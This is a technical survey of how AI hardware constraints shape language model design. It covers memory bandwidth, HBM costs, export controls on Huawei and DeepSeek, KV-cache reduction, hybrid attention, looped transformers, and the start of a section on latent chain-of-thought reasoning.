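A car or a robot usually runs a model for one user, so it can't share each read of the model's weights across many requests. Designing the model to fit the chip therefore helps more than it does when many users share the hardware. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws* reports that a model designed for a small Nvidia chip ran as fast as an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 19% lower perplexity.

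### The memory wall

Engineers have worried for decades that memory would fall behind processors, a problem William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1995. Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server chips tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. In total, arithmetic became about 60,000 times faster, memory 100 times and links 30 times.

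Chip makers have recently sped up arithmetic partly by using less precise numbers, which also take fewer bytes to move. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, exclude this effect by comparing Nvidia chips at a fixed 64-bit precision. From 2012 to 2022, arithmetic speed grew 80-fold and memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening.

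By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the world's installed chips is growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than their total computing power, which is growing 3.4-fold. These totals depend on which chips people buy as well as on how chips improve, and buyers who mainly want inference have good reason to choose chips with more bandwidth. Memory makers are also responding with HBM4, the 2026 generation, which by Ma and Patterson's figures has twice as many connections per stack as the previous one.

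Still, Nvidia's GB300 rack can do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic per second than the GB200 rack, with no more memory bandwidth. Memory will probably keep limiting decoding until 2030, but the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth may not widen every year.

Bandwidth has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make and package. The cost per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by 46% between 2022 and 2025. Unexpected demand pushed up the price of all kinds of memory in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the prices of HBM and ordinary memory to diverge again in the long run. A fourfold increase in the capacity of memory chips used to take three to six years, but the current one will take more than ten.

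Moving data also uses electricity. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) note in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that, for many current models, moving a byte can take more energy than performing an operation. Operators of data centres with a fixed power supply therefore have a second reason to prefer models that read less memory.

### The growing cost of inference

Ma and Patterson write that the cost of inference now determines whether AI is economically viable. They cite forecasts that annual sales of inference chips will grow four- to sixfold over the next five to eight years.

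Inference can quickly use as much arithmetic as training. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and inference about two, so serving three tokens takes about as much arithmetic as training on one. According to Epoch AI, Google recently said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second. If all of them went through a single model trained on 30 trillion tokens, inference would match the arithmetic of the training run in about 21 hours.

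This exaggerates inference's share of spending, because Google spreads its traffic over many models, presumably including small ones, and developers run many experiments before a final training run. But part of the training budget goes to decoding, because a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning has to write out a great many attempted answers.

The supply of chips is growing quickly, but more slowly than before. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Raw computing power understates the improvement for inference, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to chip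 sales and finds that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Demand for tokens seems to be growing faster still, at about tenfold a year by the measures Epoch AI could find. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in use at the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Its estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, so whether the world is short of chips depends heavily on how long the prompts are.

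Agents often have long prompts because they carry a history of everything they have read and done. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that long conversations fill HBM, so operators have to move caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. Developers have a direct financial incentive to change the architecture, because a model that needs less cache can serve more customers with the same chips.

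### Chips on sale and chips on paper

GPUs are the most flexible of the common AI chips, and Google's TPUs give up some of that flexibility. A TPU passes numbers through a grid of arithmetic units, so each number it loads is used in many multiplications. Yazdanbakhsh (2025) reports in *Beyond Moore's Law* that TPUs achieved 30 to 80 times more operations per watt on neural networks. Xu and colleagues write that TPUs work best on large, regular matrices. When the input length varies, the operator may have to pad the input with blanks or recompile the program, and mixture-of-experts models can leave some units idle.

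TPUs are effectively a mass-market product. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which makes them for Google, shipped about 800,000 in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. But Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, wrote in January 2026 that nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for language model inference. Earlier inference versions were mostly cut-down training chips.

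Groq and Cerebras tried to avoid the memory wall by keeping all the weights in SRAM, a type of memory on the processor itself that is very fast but takes up a lot of space. Groq's first chip held about 230 MB, so the 70 GB model would need more than 300 chips. Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, and its third-generation version holds 44 GB. These designs favour small models and fast answers for individual users. Ma and Patterson write that the idea was plausible when the companies started a decade ago, but language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory and both companies had to add external memory.

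The start-up Taalas goes further and builds a model's weights into the circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them, and has demonstrated this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Such a chip suits a model that stays useful for years without changes. A developer who finds a fault can adjust the model with small sets of extra weights, but replacing the model means making a new chip. Xu and colleagues describe a similar weakness in less extreme fixed-function chips, which may have to pass work to another processor when a model uses a new form of attention.

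Other designs split inference between chips. Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill, in 2025. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) predicts more of this specialisation because agents doing different jobs need very different ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth.

Nvidia's main Rubin chip has begun shipping, although the company had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia claims that a Rubin rack serves up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack on one coding-agent test, when each user receives 160 tokens per second. More generally, it claims a 5.4-fold gain for Rubin over the previous generation. The 30-fold figure is a best case, and the older rack can presumably serve very few users at that speed.

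Yazdanbakhsh shares Hooker's worry about specialised chips, because chips designed around the transformers of 2020 could soon be outdated if models adopt new kinds of attention. Yazdanbakhsh recommends hardware that engineers can reprogram after manufacture. Chip makers have a commercial reason to follow this advice, since models change every few months and a chip takes years to develop.

### Huawei under export controls

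US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, HBM and the machines that make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because each Ascend is also much weaker, their combined computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

The main bottleneck is HBM, so Huawei made two versions of one processor. The Ascend 950PR, already in mass production, probably uses cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second, and Huawei sells it for prefill. Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has a bandwidth of 4 TB per second. It planned to release the 950DT in the last quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of the 950DT that year.

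The 950DT is better balanced for decoding than Nvidia's B300. At 4 bits per weight, it needs a batch of about 125 requests to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 420 for the B300. If the 950DT costs around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese developer who could buy enough 950DTs would be at less of a disadvantage in running language models than in computing power.

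This balance may not last. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. If so, Chinese developers will be short of computing power rather than memory, and will have less reason than American ones to choose architectures that use more computation to save memory.

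Political decisions could make this forecast wrong sooner than engineering advances could. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

### Memory that may arrive by 2030

Some planned kinds of memory would change which models suit AI chips. One is high-bandwidth flash, which SanDisk proposed and is now developing with SK Hynix. It stacks the type of memory used in solid-state drives. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, one stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for HBM4, and would read data at the same speed as HBM4 after an initial delay. But that delay is microseconds for each read, and flash wears out if a program keeps rewriting it. It would therefore suit weights, which don't change during inference,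 but not a KV cache, which changes with every token. This would favour models with an enormous number of weights, such as very large mixtures of experts.

*AI+HW 2035* (2026) also predicts a memory hierarchy, with the fastest memory close to the processor and cheaper, slower memory holding most of a large model.

Another approach is to stack the processor and memory vertically. Putting arithmetic units in the base of an HBM stack would cut power use by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth, and custom designs could also raise the bandwidth. These stacks are hard to cool, so Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor more slowly, since decoding needs little arithmetic. Such a chip would have less spare arithmetic capacity than today's, which would weaken the case for models that use a lot of arithmetic.

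Even with faster memory, the links between chips would still slow decoding. A large model runs on many chips at once, and during decoding the chips exchange small messages so often that the delay on each message matters more than the bandwidth of the link. Engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the network so that messages pass through fewer chips.

The directions in the table assume that no planned type of memory reaches the mass market early and that export controls stay roughly as they are.

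| Constraint | Likely direction to about 2030 | Model features it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | Still the main limit on decoding, though the gap with arithmetic may stop widening | More arithmetic per byte read: low-precision weights, several tokens per pass, perhaps looped transformers, which reuse their layers |
| HBM capacity and price | Scarce and expensive; flash could relieve the shortage for weights but not for caches | Small KV caches, fixed-size memories; with flash, very large mixtures of experts |
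| Links between chips | Slower to improve than arithmetic or memory | Models that fit on few chips or exchange little data between them |
| Supply of computing power | Growing about 2.5- to 3.4-fold a year, against roughly tenfold for token demand | Fewer or cheaper output tokens, smaller models |
| Specialised circuits | More chips for particular phases of inference, and perhaps for particular models | Large, regular matrix multiplications and designs that rarely change |
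| Export controls on China | Memory shortage easing, arithmetic gap growing | Low memory use at first, then low arithmetic |

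## How have chip limits already changed the design of language models?

Most language models are still transformers, but chip limits have changed much of the 2017 design. The biggest changes are responses to the size of the key-value cache.

Each layer of a transformer runs many copies of attention side by side, known as heads. In the original design, every head stores its own key and value for every token. Suppose a model has 80 layers with 64 heads each, every key and value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. The cache for one token then takes

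80 layers × 64 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 2,621,440 bytes

or about 2.6 MB. A text of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs 344 GB. Four H100 chips could not hold that, even for a single user.

### Smaller caches

The most common remedy is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. If the 64 heads form 8 groups, the cache shrinks eightfold, to 328 KB per token and 43 GB for the whole text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same size per token for Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from Alibaba. Each head still has its own query, but the heads in a group can no longer store different information about a token.

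The Chinese company DeepSeek, where Zhao and colleagues work, uses latent attention instead. During training, the model learns to compress the keys and values of all its heads into one short list of numbers, the latent vector, and it caches only that list. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70 KB per token, or 576 numbers per layer, compared with 2,048 in the grouped design above. Latent attention needs extra arithmetic to use the compressed list, but a chip limited by memory speed has unused capacity to do it.

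A model can also keep only the most recent tokens, which caps the size of the cache but makes it harder to reason over long texts. Sparse attention keeps the older tokens and reads only a few of them at a time. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a small component called an indexer gives every stored entry *s* a score,

Σₕ *w*ₕ max(0, *q*ₕ · *k*ₛ)

where *k*ₛ is a short key for that entry, and the queries *q*ₕ and weights *w*ₕ come from the current token. The layer then runs ordinary attention on the highest-scoring entries. If the indexer misses an important entry, that layer can't use it.

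Selecting entries reduces reading and arithmetic but saves no storage, because a later token may need an entry that the current token skipped. V4 models therefore also merge neighbouring tokens into single entries, and keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller version, V4-Flash, has 21 layers that select 512 entries each and 20 that read every entry in a cache compressed 128 to 1. For a text of a million tokens, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries. For a text of that length, V4 models' caches are about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design with eight groups.

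*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes three savings that multiply together: smaller cache entries, fewer entries, and fewer layers that keep their own cache. Some of the model's layers reuse an earlier layer's cache, and some also reuse its selection. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token.

| Model | Method | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-layer example | Separate keys and values | 2,621 KB | 344 GB |
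| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query attention | 516 KB | 68 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Grouped-query attention | 328 KB | 43 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent attention | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compressed sparse attention, shared across layers | 0.89 KB | 0.12 GB |

These models differ in size. The last figure also leaves out the window of recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the text, and is lower partly because that model stores numbers in about 4 bits instead of 16. But these differences are far too small to explain the trend.

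The arithmetic per token has also stopped growing much as the text gets longer. In V4.1-Flash's decoder, one layer scans the whole text and picks out candidate positions (16,384, for example), and later layers search only those. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter.

### Mixtures of experts and smaller numbers

In a mixture of experts, a small router picks the sub-networks that each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Zhao and colleagues report that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a conventional model with 72 billion weights and 2,448 billion for one with 405 billion weights.

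The extra weights are useful even when most of them are idle. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) added experts to a transformer with about a billion weights. Its average accuracy on five tests rose from 52.0% to 55.8% with the same training computation, but its total size almost quadrupled.

The main drawback of a mixture of experts is its size, because the chips have to hold every expert in case a token needs it. Serving many users also becomes harder. V3's router sends each token to eight of 256 experts, so each expert receives an average of one token in 32. With a conventional model, about 300 simultaneous requests would keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. To give each expert 300 tokens at a time, an operator would need about 9,600 requests, spread over many chips. If each request had 8,000 tokens of history, the caches would take 25 TB with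 Qwen's design and 5.4 TB with V3's, so a small cache is even more valuable with a mixture of experts.

The chips also have to send each token's numbers to its experts and back in every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that ordinary links between machines would limit V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user, even if arithmetic took no time. The faster links in a rack of 72 GB200 chips would raise this theoretical limit to about 1,200.

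Storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they take and the time needed to read them. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic, after finding that this lowered accuracy by less than 0.25%, in relative terms, in two smaller models. V4 stores its experts' weights in 4 bits. On current chips this saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one takes as long as multiplying two 8-bit numbers.

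Chips also influence which number formats get used. DeepSeek's engineers devised an 8-bit format with logarithmic spacing and found that it gave better training accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats. They wanted to use it for sending data between chips, but dropped it because Nvidia's chips had no circuits for it and converting the numbers could have added 50% to 100% overhead. This is a small but clear example of Hooker's hardware lottery, since the format was more accurate but didn't suit the available chips.

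Chip support also affected DeepSeek's choice of 4-bit number formats. For V4's indexer, DeepSeek chose a standard format that many chips support, although other formats were more accurate in its tests. It could use a more accurate format for V4.1-Flash's main cache because the chip only stores numbers in that format and converts them before doing arithmetic.

### DeepSeek's restricted chips

DeepSeek is close to a natural experiment because US export controls led to slower links between its chips. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made to comply with the controls. For the H800, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 GB per second.

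DeepSeek built V3 as a mixture of experts even though the links between its machines were slow and this design sends far more data between chips than a conventional model does. It presumably did so because it was even shorter of total computing power, and it changed the router to suit the links. In practice, a chip could send about 160 GB per second within its machine but only 40 GB per second to another machine. DeepSeek's engineers spread V3's 256 experts over eight machines and allowed each token to use experts on at most four of them. A token crosses the slow link once for each machine, and the faster internal links pass it on to the right chips. The four-machine limit halves the worst-case traffic between machines, but it means that the experts a token can use together depend partly on where the engineers put them.

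V4 removed this limit. Its software splits the experts into waves, so that one wave can compute while data for the next is travelling. This hides the delay if computing takes longer than communication. An expert of width *d* does 6*hd* operations on a token of *h* numbers, and sending the token there and back takes 3*h* bytes, which gives 2*d* operations per byte. For V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, this is 6,144. If a chip's peak speed divided by its link bandwidth is below that number, the links don't hold the model back. *DeepSeek-V4* advises chip makers to aim for this balance instead of making links ever faster.

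The part of DeepSeek-V3's design most clearly due to export controls disappeared within one generation, after better software made it unnecessary. Latent attention and mixtures of experts lasted longer, but they save memory and arithmetic on any chip, so it is hard to credit them to the restrictions.

DeepSeek is now moving to Huawei's chips. It tested V4's scheme for overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. In June 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported that a team had carried out the later stages of V4-Pro's training on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Pre-training is more demanding, and *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chip makers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training.

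By December, Huawei's chips were serving DeepSeek's customers. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the company's figures for V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950DT. The average prompt had 98,440 tokens, and the model wrote 138 tokens per second for each user. The system could reload cached results for 97.2% of the input tokens, so the average prompt had fewer than 2,800 new tokens to process. At that rate of reuse, storing and moving old caches matters more than processing new text, which helps explain why DeepSeek worked so hard to shrink the caches.

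Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that the two companies need each other because DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to show what its chips can do. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

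DeepSeek's V5 would be a better test than V3, because the same developer would be training on a very different chip. So far, DeepSeek has mostly continued what it was already doing as it moves to Huawei's chips. Its models' cache per token had been shrinking since the second generation, when the company still depended on Nvidia.

### Attention mixed with recurrence

Some developers have gone further and replaced most of the attention layers with layers whose memory never grows. Linear attention does this by removing the softmax. The output for a query *q* is then a sum over the earlier tokens,

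Σᵢ (*q* · *k*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ = (Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ)*q*

The sum in brackets on the right doesn't involve the query, so the model can keep it as one matrix *S* and add *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ to it for each new token. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, *S* has 16,384 entries per head. An ordinary cache reaches that size at 64 tokens, and at 131,072 tokens it is 2,048 times as large as *S*.

The drawback is that the matrix returns a stored value exactly only if its key is at right angles to all the other keys. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 such keys, so in a longer text the matrix starts to return mixtures of the stored values.

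State-space layers such as Mamba also have a fixed-size memory, and they update it with a linear step, which lets them train in parallel. Mamba uses the current token to set how fast it forgets and what it writes to and reads from memory, so it can keep a name and drop a filler word. Mamba-2 rewrote the calculation as matrix multiplications to suit GPUs and TPUs. Later designs, such as Gated DeltaNet, can also erase the old value stored under a key before writing a new one.

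All these layers are still weak at exact recall, so most developers keep some full attention. Bae and colleagues at Meta compared such hybrids with other designs, using models of about a billion weights trained with equal computation.

| Design | Loss on web text | Average accuracy | Cache at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 52.0% | 256 MiB |
| Mostly sliding-window attention | 2.724 | 53.8% | 63 MiB |
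| Mamba-2 | 2.736 | 53.5% | 13 MiB |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.716 | 54.0% | 43 MiB |
| Hybrid, both types within some layers | 2.709 | 54.9% | 38 MiB |

Lower loss means better prediction. The designs that needed less computation had an advantage here, since they could train on about 20% more text for the same total. When all the models trained on the same amount of text, pure Mamba did slightly worse than the transformer, but both hybrids still beat it. The hybrids could also find a number hidden in a text up to about one and a half times as long as those they trained on, while the transformer failed almost completely beyond its training length.

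Bae and colleagues got the best predictions from equal numbers of attention and Mamba layers, but they recommend about five Mamba layers for each attention layer as a compromise between quality and speed. Tests of 72 models with up to 1.3 billion weights and several kinds of linear attention point to a similar range, three to six linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. The ratio barely affected ordinary text prediction in those tests, but models with more full attention recalled details better.

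The Allen Institute for AI's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) compares two models with 7 billion weights and closely matched training, the transformer Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. The hybrid's loss was about 0.04 lower on nouns, verbs and adjectives, meaning the probability it gave the right word was about 4% higher. The gap was about 0.02 on words such as "the" and "of", and almost zero on closing brackets and on phrases that repeated earlier text, where attention can look up the answer.

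In more controlled tests, Li and Merrill (2026) found in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* that the hybrid was better at keeping track of whom a pronoun referred to and how people and objects changed, while the transformer was better at matching brackets. The two types of layer seem to do different jobs, so the hybrid's advantage isn't only that it uses less memory.

### MiniMax returns to full attention

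In early 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax released MiniMax-01, a full-scale hybrid model with seven linear-attention layers for each layer of full attention. It gave up the hybrid design in M2, released in October 2025, which used full attention in every layer, although this meant long texts took much more computation to process.

MiniMax's engineers said their hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests, but larger versions were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. That is a reason to be cautious about the comparisons above, in which the largest model had only 7 billion weights. The engineers also complained about immature software. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision numbers and didn't yet work well with cache reuse or speculative decoding, so it saved less in practice than in theory. Full attention won partly on quality and partly because years of engineering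 had made it more efficient than it looked.

It did not keep its place for long. In December 2026 MiniMax released M4, which has 2.74 trillion weights, 66 billion of them active for each token, and accepts texts of a million tokens. All 68 of its attention layers use sparse attention, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*. A Chinese review, 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), describes how solid-state drives help reduce its running costs.

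中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026), another Chinese report, compares M4 on Huawei's 950DT with a rival model, Kimi-K3.1, on Nvidia's GB300. With each user receiving 100 tokens per second, M4's output per chip was about three times as high, although the 950DT has half the memory and 13% of the computing power. Because both the model and the chip differ, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from sparse attention. But it shows why MiniMax had a strong incentive to leave full attention again. Someone who knew in 2025 only that memory was scarce could have predicted that MiniMax would leave full attention, but might well have expected it to return to linear attention instead of using sparse attention.

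## Do hardware costs favour models that reason without writing it down?

Hardware costs partly favour models that reason without writing it down. A transformer has to read its weights for every token it writes, which makes long written reasoning slow and expensive. But most of the alternatives read the weights just as often, and some are much harder to train.

On an H100, the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier decoding example takes 21 ms to generate each token when serving one user. A 10,000-token chain of thought therefore takes three and a half minutes, and it adds 1.6 GB to the key-value cache.

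Text also carries little information per token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, point out that a token chosen from a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens carries at most log₂|*V*| bits, which is 16 bits for a vocabulary of 65,536. A hidden state of 5,280 numbers takes up 84,480 bits at 16-bit precision, though much of that precision is presumably noise. Later tokens can still get some of the rest of the state from the cache, but only in layers above the one that computed it. For lower layers to use a result from the top of the model, the model first has to write it down.

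Latent reasoning avoids this by keeping the reasoning in the model's internal numbers. Several methods do this, and their hardware costs differ considerably.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers more than once before predicting the next one. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers predict the next token. On each loop, the block receives its previous output together with the processed input. With 32 loops, the average in training, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

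The loops clearly improve Huginn's performance. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored about zero with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin model that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens, the twin solved about 2% of the problems and Huginn about 10%. However, the twin took far less arithmetic to train, since training Huginn took nearly as much as training a 32-billion-weight transformer.

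Looping saves storage, and it can reduce traffic between chips during training. Huginn was small enough to train without splitting its layers across chips, which helps when the links between chips are slow.

Running the same block of layers repeatedly saves memory traffic during decoding only if the block's weights stay on the processor between passes. Huginn's repeated block is too large for that. It has about 1.5 billion weights, which take up 1.5 GB at 8 bits each, while an H100's on-chip cache holds 50 MB. Running the block 32 times therefore means reading about 48 GB from memory per token, as much as for a conventional model with 48 billion weights at the same precision.

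Whether a looped model can reuse weights already in the cache depends partly on the order of its loops. Huginn runs its whole block and then starts again, so the later layers push the earlier ones out of the cache. Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model described in *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), runs layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on. It has 27 layers and 20 billion weights, 2 billion of them active for each token. At 8 bits per weight, even one layer takes about 740 MB, about 15 times the size of an H100's cache. A single token needs at most about 74 MB of that, but it may use different experts on the second pass. If the layer were spread over a rack of 72 chips, each chip would hold about 10 MB, and the second pass could reuse weights already in the cache.

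Layer-by-layer looping therefore makes the saving possible on large systems, but nobody seems to have measured it. Gao and colleagues argue that their ordering makes training more efficient, and say they have not yet studied inference systematically.

Looping also enlarges the cache of earlier tokens, because each pass normally stores its own keys and values. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could overwrite old entries and keep only four loops' worth without losing quality on a conversation test. Loopie's 54 layer passes need about as many entries as the 48 layers of the conventional model it was designed to beat.

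### Running the loops side by side

The parallel loop transformer suits current chips better than ordinary looping, where loop 2 can't start on a token until loop 1 has finished with it. In the parallel version, loop 2 takes loop 1's result for the previous token, which is already available, and adds the current token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it). The chip can then run all the loops at once and read the weights only once. In the 70-billion-weight example, two ordinary loops would take 42 ms per token for one user, while two parallel loops would still take about 21 ms. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time because the arithmetic units were mostly idle.

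The drawback is that each loop works with slightly out-of-date information. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-weight programming models of this type on 18 trillion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the version with one loop scored 43.0%, the version with two 64.4%, and the version with three 27.6%. They found that the mismatch between neighbouring tokens stayed about the same at every loop, while the benefit of another loop shrank quickly after the second.

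This collapse may be a fault of that particular design. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) found that the two inputs to each loop often differed greatly in size, so one drowned out the other. They rescaled both before combining them. With a billion weights and two loops, the corrected version predicted text better than ordinary looping, and with four loops it remained competitive. But it kept a separate cache for each loop, so it saved less memory than the original design.

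Ordinary looping has limits too. Ekbote and colleagues tried up to 32 loops and found that each extra loop helped less, until quality levelled off or fell, or training became unstable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues began training their Ouro models with eight loops and cut the number to four after training became unstable (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports that, without special stabilising techniques, a small model predicted text worse with three loops than with one.

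| Model | Weights | Loops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 on average | Roughly level with OLMo-7B, an early 7-billion-weight open model |
| Ouro | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | 4 | Matched conventional models with 4 and 8 billion weights on most tests |
| Loopie | 20 billion (2 billion active) | 2 | Beat a 30-billion-weight model given the same training time |
| LoopCoder-v2 | 7 billion | 1 to 4 | Best with 2, worse with 3 or more |

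A model with a low loop count can still perform a long chain of hidden computation. The larger Ouro model has 48 layers, so four loops take each token through 192 layers of computation. Loopie takes each token through 54, which is hardly more than in an ordinary model.

### Extra loops against extra weights

Ouro looks less impressive once we count computation. Gao and colleagues point out that running 2.6 billion weights four times takes about as much computation as running 10.4 billion once. The old rule in this field is that, for the same training computation, adding weights helps more than adding loops.

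Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this by training 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops. Every model ran 20 layers in total, so models with more loops had fewer distinct layers. A looped model predicted text about as well as a conventional one with

*N*ₒ + *r*^0.46 × *N*ᵣ

weights, where *N*ₒ is the number of weights used once, *N*ᵣ the number in the repeated block and *r* the number of loops. If the exponent were 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one, and if it were 0, repetition would be useless. Under this formula, a 410-million-weight model with four loops performs like a conventional model with 580 million weights but costs as much to train as one with a billion.

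The exponent depends on the design. Training only through the last few loops, a shortcut that Huginn used, lowered it to 0.38, while adding connections between loops raised it to 0.65. No design tested raised it to 1. In a separate run with about 20 times the computation of the largest budget in the other runs, the four-loop model was still behind, giving the right token a probability about 6% lower on average.

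Gao and colleagues say that Loopie overturns the rule. They started with a conventional mixture of experts with 30 billion weights and 48 layers, halved the number of layers and ran each layer twice. The looped model did the same amount of arithmetic but stored fewer intermediate results during training. This freed enough memory for each chip to process twice as many texts at a time, which made training more efficient. They used the time saved to train a wider and slightly deeper model. Loopie fell behind the conventional model at first, overtook it after about 600 billion tokens and was still ahead at 800 billion.

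The two models had equal training time, but Gao and colleagues estimate that Loopie did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token. Comparing by time is reasonable because developers pay for chip time, but the result does not contradict Schwethelm and colleagues, who counted FLOP. Loopie's advantage is also a small hardware lottery, because scarce memory favours the looped model. On chips with more memory, the conventional model could process larger batches as well, and Loopie's lead would probably shrink.

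*LoopMoE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against the rule. It compared a looped model with an unlooped one, matching FLOP per token and then adding experts until the total weights matched too. The looped model had 3 billion weights and ran a block of layers four times. It scored higher on every test but one of the nine, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but its average score was only about one percentage point higher (35.9% against 34.8%).

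Ekbote and colleagues found another case where looping helps. Small models with two loops reached a given quality with less training computation than conventional models of the same size trained on twice as much text. Both kinds had already trained on far more text than is efficient for their size, as developers often do to make a model cheap to run. But when the researchers added weights instead, by doubling the number of distinct layers, the deeper model did better than looped models that had used similar training computation.

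So looping is now roughly competitive, and most attractive to developers who are short of memory. Two loops seem to provide most of the benefit. Hardware gives developers much less reason to build models that loop dozens of times before each word.

### Thoughts that never become words

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", lets a model do part of its reasoning without writing it down. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. An ordinary model turns its last hidden state into a token and feeds that token back in as the next input. Coconut feeds the hidden state straight back in instead. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to writing text.

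*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that direct supervision is infeasible because nobody knows the correct hidden state at each step. Coconut instead learns in stages. It trains first on complete written solutions, then with hidden thoughts replacing the first written step, then the first two, and so on. The model is scored only on the text that remains, so a hidden thought has to help it predict the later steps.

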